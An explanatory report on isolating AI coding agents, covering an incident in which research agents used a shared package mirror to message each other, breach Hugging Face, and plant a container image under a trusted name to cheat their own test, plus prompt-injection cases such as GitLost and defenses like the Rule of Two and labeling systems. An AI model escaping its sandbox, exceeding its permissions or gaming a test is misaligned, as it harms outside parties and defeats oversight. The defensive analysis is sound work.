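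The agents on this board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages. They could see each other's package requests even before they began to communicate, because Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, which were missing a small part of the activity. They didn't investigate the events of May, so the description of those events relies on OpenAI's account.

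One agent also tried to use the mirror to cheat on its own test. Agents had prepared a container image (a packaged set of files from which a container starts), and this agent made the mirror store it under the name of a trusted image so that the system it was supposed to attack would start from it and run the code inside. Any other job that requested the trusted image could have run the code too, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

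### What OpenAI changed afterwards

On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents. It blocked the sandboxes' access to the mirror, then removed the mirror from that research environment. It also required every job there to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing network access.

Under the newer rules, a high-risk job can't reach the internet directly or through another system, with one exception. Two separate layers enforce the network limits, and a compromised service should not be able to change its own limits. OpenAI is also expanding its automated monitoring of models' reasoning. It believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

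The exception is a service that gives some jobs cached web content. In May, agents used a web cache to set up a relay on Hugging Face, so this service needs as much scrutiny as the mirror did.

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames the incident on a familiar design mistake, isolating the agents from each other but letting all of them reach one component with network access. That explains why one compromised service did so much damage. But the agents' abilities also mattered, because they found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product within weeks. A company that assumed nobody inside its sandboxes could do this might reasonably have judged the same design safe enough.

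### How far this applies to ordinary coding work

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran ExploitGym without many of the protections that customers get. The agents had no filters to block hacking, no production instructions to stay within bounds, and no Auto-review. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype trained to be persistent. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

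The incident therefore doesn't show how often a coding agent will attack a mirror. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise such systems when they ran with the production software and instructions. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. METR's investigators didn't check these results.

But the mirror's flaws existed regardless of the model's safeguards, and an attacker who steers a capable agent with injected text could look for similar ones. The first notes also came from agents that lacked a file they needed, a routine problem in software work, rather than from agents in hacking tests. Those agents were in training, where OpenAI often leaves out its production protections, so a customer's agent would probably be less likely to do the same. A company whose developers use several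 models can't assume they are all equally restrained.

### Installation scripts and unknown packages

Even a flawless mirror delivers whatever strangers have published, unless someone selects which packages it carries. Many packages contain installation scripts, which a package manager may run automatically, for instance to compile part of the package. The script's author can therefore run code in the sandbox before the project uses the package.

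In August 2026, news outlets reported a test of what coding agents will install. The researcher Alon Hertz scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for llms.txt files, which are versions of a website's documentation meant for AI agents (Heaton, 2026, *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*). Hertz found 8,265 of these files, and 120 of them named packages or domains that nobody had registered. Together they contained 227 installation commands.

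Hertz registered some of the names and published harmless packages that did nothing except contact a server when installed. The first contact came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and dozens more came from other companies. The packages recorded which program had installed them, and the records showed Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

The agents were following instructions from the suppliers' own websites, which nobody had tampered with, so there was no attacker's text to resist. The test doesn't show how many agents read such a file and declined to install anything, or how many of the installations happened in a sandbox. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), the researchers work for a startup that is still in stealth, and such companies benefit from publicity. Still, the contacts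 came from real company networks. A mirror that fetches any package on request would have delivered these packages too, although a sandbox with no other connection should have stopped them from contacting Hertz's server.

Package managers have started to restrict installation scripts. npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, used to run them automatically. Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) reports that version 12, released on July 8, runs a dependency's scripts only if the project allows them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that the block also covers packages that compile code during installation, so some projects will fail until a developer makes an exception.

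Blocking install scripts doesn't always prevent a package from running code during installation. GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026) warned that packages fetched directly from a Git repository could still do so, and announced a setting to refuse them. Malicious code in a package can also run later, when the tests or the application load it.

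### MCP servers and connectors

An MCP server can run locally on the user's computer or remotely on someone else's. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine. Some had to move because they needed programs on the host. Moving the rest made them easier to audit and less likely to break, and made Cowork work like Anthropic's desktop app, where administrators decide which local servers to enable.

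A malicious or badly written tool server running on the host can open whatever the user can, whereas inside the virtual machine it could reach only the shared folders and the permitted network addresses. The agent can also use a server on the host to do things that the virtual machine would have blocked, just as it could if it had access to the host's Docker service. If one of the server's tools has a flaw that lets a caller run commands, an agent could use it to act on the host without escaping the virtual machine.

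Anthropic's choice makes sense for a server that has to query a database on the host. It is harder to justify for one that only converts documents, which could do the same work inside the virtual machine with much less access. Deciding case by case would keep more of the protection, but administrators would have to support both arrangements and deal with the servers that break.

A remote server doesn't run on the user's computer, so it receives only what the agent sends it, but its operator can change it at any time. Anthropic points out that a user can read a local tool's code and pin its version, whereas a remote tool may behave differently after the user has approved it. For example, a tool that searches bug reports could start returning hidden instructions while keeping the same name and approval. A local server can also change this way if it downloads its newest version each time it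 starts.

Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors (ready-made links to outside services) in its directory after listing them. It advises users to treat any others as untrusted and to test them first with invented data, somewhere a malicious tool can do little harm. Testing can help find a tool that is already malicious, but it can't reveal changes the operator will make later.

A tool that contains no malware can still deliver an attacker's text. For example, a GitHub connector may pass every malware check and still bring a README with malicious instructions into the agent's input. Anthropic therefore recommends inspecting what tools return before the model reads it, although inspection slows each call and misses some attacks.

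### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What remains possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mirror | Storing files or publishing packages | Exploiting the mirror's flaws, or leaving traces through requests | Agents need somewhere else to put their build results |
| Pinned and preloaded packages | Unexpected versions and requests to outside servers | Harm from a package that was malicious when someone chose it | Someone has to choose the packages in advance |
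| Separate mirror for each job | Messages between jobs, and bad files spreading to other jobs | Reaching the internet through a flaw in a connected mirror | More storage, repeated downloads and more servers to update |
| Narrow tool permissions | Actions that the job doesn't need | Misuse of the actions it does need | Setup for every tool, and delays when the agent needs another |

Making a mirror read-only is hard. In the July incident, permission to install packages was enough to post messages. If a mirror fetches packages on demand, a request for a package it doesn't have makes it store a copy, which other sandboxes may be able to detect. A mirror filled in advance and disconnected from the internet doesn't have to store anything in response to a request.

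GitLab recommends that companies that need packages on demand block the mirror's administrative functions, limit which servers it can contact, monitor it for unusual traffic, and protect it as though it were exposed to the open internet. Limiting the mirror's connections seems the most valuable of these steps, because a limit enforced by a separate system can hold even after an agent takes over the mirror. But the mirror still has to reach the public registries, where strangers can publish packages.

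Pinning means fixing the exact version of each package. A version number alone doesn't guarantee the contents of the files, so the pin should also include a fingerprint of them. Willison quotes a July announcement that the Python registry now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before that, someone with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to a release that people had trusted for years.

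The installer also has to check the fingerprint. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw disclosed in September that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces pinned each plugin to a version that someone had reviewed, but the agents never verified that the code they received matched the reviewed version.

Comparing a download with the original publisher's fingerprint can also reveal that an intermediary served an altered copy. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), Cursor's extension marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours on October 29, while Anthropic's own channels were unaffected. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the tampered extension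 gathered information about the host and tried to open a tunnel to it.

A mirror can also hold back new releases for a day or so, since people often discover malicious ones quickly. In February, somebody used a stolen token to publish a version of the coding agent Cline whose installation script installed a second agent on the developer's machine. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that this version stayed online for roughly eight hours. blog.stephane-robert.info's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code* notes that the JavaScript package manager pnpm has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April, while npm offers a delay but leaves it off by default. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to make exceptions.

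The safest place to set a tool server's permissions is the account it uses. Hiding a "delete" tool from the model does little good if the server logs in with an account that can delete things, because a flaw in another tool might let the agent delete them anyway. If the account can only read, that limit holds even when the server has a flaw.

### The registry in the dependency upgrade

Before the agent starts, the company could fill a mirror with the new version of the spreadsheet library, its dependencies, and the private packages that the application already uses. The sandbox would then need neither a registry token nor a connection to either registry. The agent couldn't leak a customer's name by requesting a package with that name, because the mirror wouldn't forward the request. It also couldn't download the company's other private packages.

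For a single job, the company can put the packages in a folder and mount it read-only instead of running a mirror server, which leaves no mirror software for the agent to attack. It should compare the packages' fingerprints with those the registries publish before using them. It should also allow installation scripts only for packages that can't work without them.

This preparation takes some time and may be incomplete. If the new library conflicts with another package, the agent may need a version that nobody loaded and have to wait until someone adds it. These delays are acceptable for one planned upgrade, but a team that tries out unfamiliar packages all day would probably need a mirror that fetches on demand, with GitLab's precautions and a separate store for each job.

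The developer should also check which MCP servers the agent can call. If one runs on the host and can publish packages with the developer's login, the agent could use it to send out the customer list in a new package, even with a read-only folder and no token. The upgrade doesn't require any MCP servers, so the developer can turn them all off.

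## Can a job be divided so that no part can both read secrets and send them out?

In the dependency upgrade, most of the danger comes from giving one agent the customer's spreadsheet, a stranger's code and a way to send data out. A company can usually split the job so that no part has all three. But the parts still have to pass results to each other, and those results can carry secrets or hostile instructions.

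### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls it the lethal trifecta when an agent can read private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An attacker can then put instructions in that content telling the agent to send out the private data. Many tools can send data out in ways that aren't obvious. For example, an agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen data in the address.

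Willison advised people who combine tools themselves to avoid giving an agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. His reason was that no filter catches every attack. He thought at the time that there was a "very good chance" a model would obey instructions hidden in a web page. Recent models rarely do, but removing any one of the three prevents such instructions from leaking private data even when a model obeys them.

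Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. In one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a job needs all three properties in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions or some other reliable check must supervise it. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes, so the rule also covers an injected instruction to delete a database, even though deleting it leaks nothing.

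Both rules allow an agent to read secrets and use the network if everything it reads is trustworthy. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change live systems but reads only material from known authors. Such an agent could still leak a secret by mistake, and Meta warns that the rule isn't meant to prevent mistakes. Someone also has to decide what counts as trustworthy. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the attacker's text arrived in the user's own message, which most designs would trust.

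Ordinary coding work tends to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The source code is often private, the packages and bug reports come from strangers, and the agent needs the network or at least a way to propose changes. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a developer who makes a normal request, asking Codex to fix a reported bug. The report contains an instruction to run a short script, which sends the description of the project's latest change to an outside server.

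Wang and Zheng point out that a tighter sandbox around the whole agent doesn't solve this, because a legitimate step often needs all three. They recommend splitting the task into stages with different limits.

### Setup first, then the agent

One way to divide a job is in time. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the cloud version of Codex did this as of April 2026. It runs each task in a container on OpenAI's servers.

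1. Codex prepares a container with the repository and the user's setup script.
2. The setup script installs the project's packages. It has full internet access and can use any secrets that the user has stored for it, such as a registry token.
3. Codex removes the secrets and, by default, turns off internet access.
4. The agent edits and tests the code offline. It returns the changes, which the user can turn into a pull request.

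The agent can therefore read a stranger's package but cannot steal the token or send the source code to an outside server. Most of the work happens in the fourth step, so the user loses little as long as the setup script has installed everything the agent needs.

The setup step is riskier because a package's installation script may run while it has access to both the token and the whole internet. The company can block such scripts or load the packages in advance.

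A bad package can also affect later tasks, because Codex saves a container's state after setup and keeps it for up to 12 hours to save time. Business and Enterprise users who share an environment also share this saved state, so a colleague's task could start with the bad package already installed.

Users can undo the division by accident. Codex removes only the values they store as secrets and leaves ordinary environment variables available throughout the task, so a key saved as an ordinary variable would reach the agent.

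Users can also turn the agent's internet access back on. OpenAI offers a preset list of sites that developers commonly need, including GitHub and GitLab, and a setting that blocks requests that submit data. Even with both, data can leave in the address of a requested page.

Sandlock can divide a single run in a similar way. In Wang and Zheng's example, a run installs packages, which requires the network, and then runs tests, which often doesn't. Sandlock's supervisor can detect when the test program starts and then withdraw network access. Hostile code could disguise the program's name to stop the supervisor from detecting the change, so the limits that apply from the start still matter.

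Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has within one session. It could search the web before it has seen anything private, then lose its outside connection and open internal files. The change has to be one-way, because text from the web is still in the model's input when it reads the private files. If the agent got its connection back, it would have all three properties.

### Separate processes with different powers

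Sandlock can also divide a job between the stages of a pipeline, a series of programs in which each one passes its output to the next. Each stage has its own limits on files and the network. In Wang and Zheng's example, the first stage reads a private file and passes on its contents, and the second converts the text to capitals. An attacker who took over the second stage would get whatever the first passed on but couldn't open the private folder.

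Wang and Zheng tested this separation in one of ten simple checks. A stage without permission failed to read a private folder that another stage could read. All ten checks passed, which shows that Sandlock applies its rules in ordinary cases, but not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

An agent's job could be split so that the stage that reads a stranger's text has no network access and the stage with network access has no private files. But Sandlock limits what each stage can do and doesn't control what it passes on. If one stage reads the customer list and pipes it to a stage with network access, the second stage can send the names out without either one breaking a rule. Wang and Zheng leave the choice of a safe split to the developer.

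Separating the programs also doesn't keep information separate if one agent starts every stage and reads all the output. The agent's conversation then contains both the private data and the stranger's instructions, and the agent can put the data into the next command it sends to the stage with network access. Each stage that needs a model should therefore have its own session.

### One part proposes and another carries out

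GitHub Agentic Workflows divides work by role. It runs agents on GitHub's build servers for jobs such as sorting bug reports and fixing documentation. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) and *Security Architecture* describe how an agent's request becomes a real change.

1. Before the agent starts, a program cleans up the bug report or comment that triggered the job. For example, it removes links to sites that aren't on an approved list.
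2. The agent runs in a container with read-only access to GitHub. Other containers hold the tokens for GitHub and for the model, and a firewall limits which sites the agent can reach.
3. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it files a request. The system stores the request without acting on it.
4. After the agent has finished, fixed checks remove secrets they recognize and limit the kind and number of changes, for instance to three pull requests. A second agent, which can't change anything, looks for leaked secrets and malicious code.
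5. If the requests pass, separate jobs carry them out. Each job has only the permissions for its own kind of change.

Even an agent that an attacker controls completely can't change the repository directly. But GitHub acknowledges that a compromised stage can still influence what it passes to the next one. The second agent reads what the first one wrote and by default uses the same AI engine, so text that misled the first might also mislead the second. A person may not see the result before it takes effect, because some configurations publish content or merge pull requests automatically, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.

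Deciding what the agent should be able to read is also hard. Coding agents need compilers and other tools that are already on the build server. The design GitHub described in March 2026 gives the agent's container read-only access to the server's whole file system, except for selected hidden folders. This avoids installing everything twice, but the agent can read any sensitive file that nobody thought to hide.

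In July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack called GitLost on a workflow of this kind. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes how Noma opened an issue that looked like a colleague's routine request in a public repository. The agent followed the issue's instructions, read a file from a private repository in the same organization and posted the contents as a public comment. Copilot's own safeguards blocked the instruction in one wording but not in another.

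The workflow had the lethal trifecta. It read text from strangers, had access to private repositories, and could post in public. Separating the request from the posting didn't help, because the workflow's job was to answer issues and comments were a permitted output. Willison had described the same combination in GitHub's MCP server a year earlier.

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that Noma recommended giving agents only the access they strictly need and limiting what they can publish. Restricting access is the more reliable of the two, because an agent that answers public issues has no private code to reveal if it can read only public repositories. Noma tested the attack on its own repositories, in a workflow with broad permissions, so the test doesn't show how many real workflows have such broad permissions.

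### Labels that follow the data

Another approach is to track where data came from and decide each time whether it may leave. A workflow could then post comments freely until it had read something private. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a system that labels each piece of data the agent receives, gives anything derived from that data a matching label, and checks the labels before each action.

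A label has two parts. The integrity part records whether the data is trusted, and one untrusted source makes the whole result untrusted. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. If a result draws on two sources, only people who may read both can read it. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol can read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan can read another. For a summary of both files, the permitted readers are

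{Alice, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) sets out two basic policies that use these labels. The integrity policy allows an action only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. The confidentiality policy allows data to go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader. A system can also require just one of the two. A user could then deliberately share a private file with someone new, but a stranger's text could not cause the agent to share it.

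Either policy would have blocked the GitLost comment, because the agent had read an untrusted issue and a private file before posting publicly. Microsoft uses almost the same case as its example for coding assistants.

Microsoft's research system for this is FIDES, and GitHub's Copilot CLI has an experimental version that users have to turn on. The Copilot version keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it after each tool result. It enforces policies for selected GitHub tools and doesn't yet support other MCP servers.

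GitHub Agentic Workflows uses labels too, mainly to control what the agent reads. GitHub's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes levels of trust based on who wrote the content and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. An agent that reviews code can be limited to code that maintainers have already merged. The system also tracked which data came from private repositories, but it didn't yet stop that data from leaving, so it couldn't prevent leaks between repositories.

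Both companies treat content in private repositories as trusted. This avoids many needless prompts, but a private repository often contains third-party code or a bug report that an employee copied from a customer's email. An attacker's text in either place would get a trusted label.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, separates planning from reading untrusted content. In the design, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model extracts information from untrusted content but can't give the first one instructions. An interpreter runs the plan, labels every value with its source and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call.

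A stranger can still influence which part of the plan runs. If a plan runs one set of tests when a bug report mentions Windows and another when it doesn't, whoever wrote the report chooses the command, even though none of the report's text appears in it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how CaMeL's interpreter can leave a value labeled as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also finds that labels that follow only the data are not enough for every plan. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this gap by labeling the choices as well.

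Another weakness of labeling individual values is that a value loses its label once it enters a model's conversation, for instance in a summary, as *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out. The version in Copilot CLI avoids this by labeling the whole conversation, but then a single untrusted document affects everything the agent does afterwards.

### How data-flow systems do on coding tasks

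Planning everything in advance doesn't suit debugging. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) explains that a coding agent has to run commands, look at what failed and change its approach. A plan written beforehand can't take the results into account. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that the two-model design can't do a task at all if its steps come from untrusted data. Upgrading a library can be such a task, since the library's own migration guide may list the changes the application needs.

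Kim and colleagues built Flowsh to work without a plan. It replaces the shell, the program through which an agent runs commands. It runs each command in a sandbox and observes which files the command opens and which sites it receives data from. Flowsh then combines the labels of those files and sites with the label of the agent's conversation. It holds back file changes until the command has finished, then applies them if the policy allows and otherwise asks the user. It has to check network requests before they go out, because they can't be undone.

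Flowsh also stores labels with the files. If an agent saves private data in a new file, an agent that reads the file in a later session is under the same restrictions.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with several sandboxes. In one test, every system had to ask for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. The table compares Flowsh with a permissive sandbox, which completed the most tasks.

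| Tasks | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work | 22.5 times fewer | 9.7 percentage points lower |
| 17 office tasks | 5.8 times fewer | 7.9 percentage points lower |

In normal use, a permissive sandbox lets most of these actions through. A developer who switched from one to Flowsh would get much better protection but might see more prompts. The loss of almost 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench is also a noticeable drawback, because its tasks are the closest to coding work.

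In another test, Kim and colleagues tried 19 prompt injection attacks with nobody available to approve anything. None succeeded against Flowsh, even when the attacker fully controlled what the model wrote after the injection. Some other defenses also stopped every attack, but Flowsh completed more tasks than they did. Nineteen attacks is a small number, but Flowsh applies fixed rules, so its security depends less on luck than a model's does and more on whether the labels are correct. If someone labels a private file as public, Flowsh will always allow it to be sent out.

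Twin Agent uses two models but lets them communicate during the job. The Explore Agent reads the bug report and can't run commands. The Safe Agent runs commands and writes the fix but never sees the report. At each step, the Explore Agent can send the Safe Agent a short hint, and software cuts off or blocks hints that are too long. Hu and colleagues observed that attacks on the latest models usually need long texts, so a short hint should be too short to contain an attack. This is an assumption about current models and attacks, and it may not always hold.

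Hu and colleagues tested Twin Agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. They added text to the bug reports telling the agent to write or delete a file. They report that Twin Agent prevented the attacks, still performed well on the tasks, and did better overall than stricter ways of separating the two models.

But only the bug report counted as untrusted in this test. The Safe Agent read the repository and the output of its commands directly. In a dependency upgrade, the most suspicious text is in the new library, and the limit on hints would not protect the Safe Agent because it would read that text directly.

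### Where dividing the work gets difficult

Some bugs appear only when the application is connected to a real database or service, and an offline agent can't reproduce them. In the forum thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user considered having the setup script copy secrets back into the agent's environment. That would make the keys available during debugging, but it would also undo the division. A credential proxy could let the agent use the service without seeing the key, although the agent could still misuse that access. For a single bug, a developer can run the live query and give the agent only the relevant part of the result.

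Labels can also become too restrictive. A coding agent often reads private source code and documentation written by strangers within its first few steps. From then on, strict policies would block most outside requests or send them to the user for approval. Starting a new session clears the conversation, but the agent loses what it has learned about the problem.

Somebody also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. To add an ordinary MCP server to Microsoft's experimental system, a developer has to describe the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels them, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests a shortcut that uses the tool's own description of what it does, such as whether it only reads data, but this relies on the description being accurate.

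Exceptions make the policies harder to follow. An agent that sorts new bug reports has to read text from people the project doesn't know, so requiring a high level of trust would defeat its purpose. GitHub lets maintainers approve individual items, and a project can choose to count a thumbs-up as approval. That is convenient, but a maintainer might give a thumbs-up to thank someone without checking the comment for hidden instructions.

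### The dependency upgrade in four steps

The company could combine several of these methods. A fixed script would get the packages, the agent would change the code, a separate sandbox would test the customer's spreadsheet, and a program on the host would open the pull request after the developer reviewed the changes.

| Step | Private data | Content from strangers | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the packages | Registry token | Package files, which the script doesn't run | The two registries |
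| Change the code | Source code | The new library and its documentation | The agent's patch and its messages to the model |
| Test the spreadsheet | Customer spreadsheet | The new library and the agent's changes | The test result |
| Open the pull request | Source code and a GitHub token | The reviewed patch | The company's repository |

The script that gets the packages has a token, a stranger's files and a network connection. This is acceptable because no model reads the files and no code in them runs. The program that sends requests to the model should stay outside the agent's sandbox, so that a malicious library inside it can't use the program's connection. The spreadsheet test needs neither a model nor a network connection.

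This division works well as long as the spreadsheet test passes. If the test fails, the agent needs the error message to find out why. The message might quote the row that caused the problem, including the customer's name. A malicious library could write any part of the spreadsheet into the message. Once the agent has read the message, customer data could end up in the patch and then in the pull request, where colleagues who aren't allowed to see that data could read it.

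The company could let the test return only "passed" or "failed", but this wouldn't help the agent much, and a malicious library could still leak data by controlling whether the test fails. Each run would reveal at most one bit, so leaking a twelve-letter name would take about 60 runs. A job with a few test runs would leak too little to be a serious threat, but an agent working alone might run the test hundreds of times.

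Labels would help if the error message kept the spreadsheet's label. The system could then keep the message out of the pull request, or ask the developer before including it. But if the developer pasted the message into the agent's conversation, the system would probably treat it as an ordinary, unlabeled request from the user.

The best solution is for the developer to look at the failure and invent a row that causes the same error. The agent can then see the full error message and run the test as often as needed. This takes some of the developer's time and only works if they can reproduce the error.
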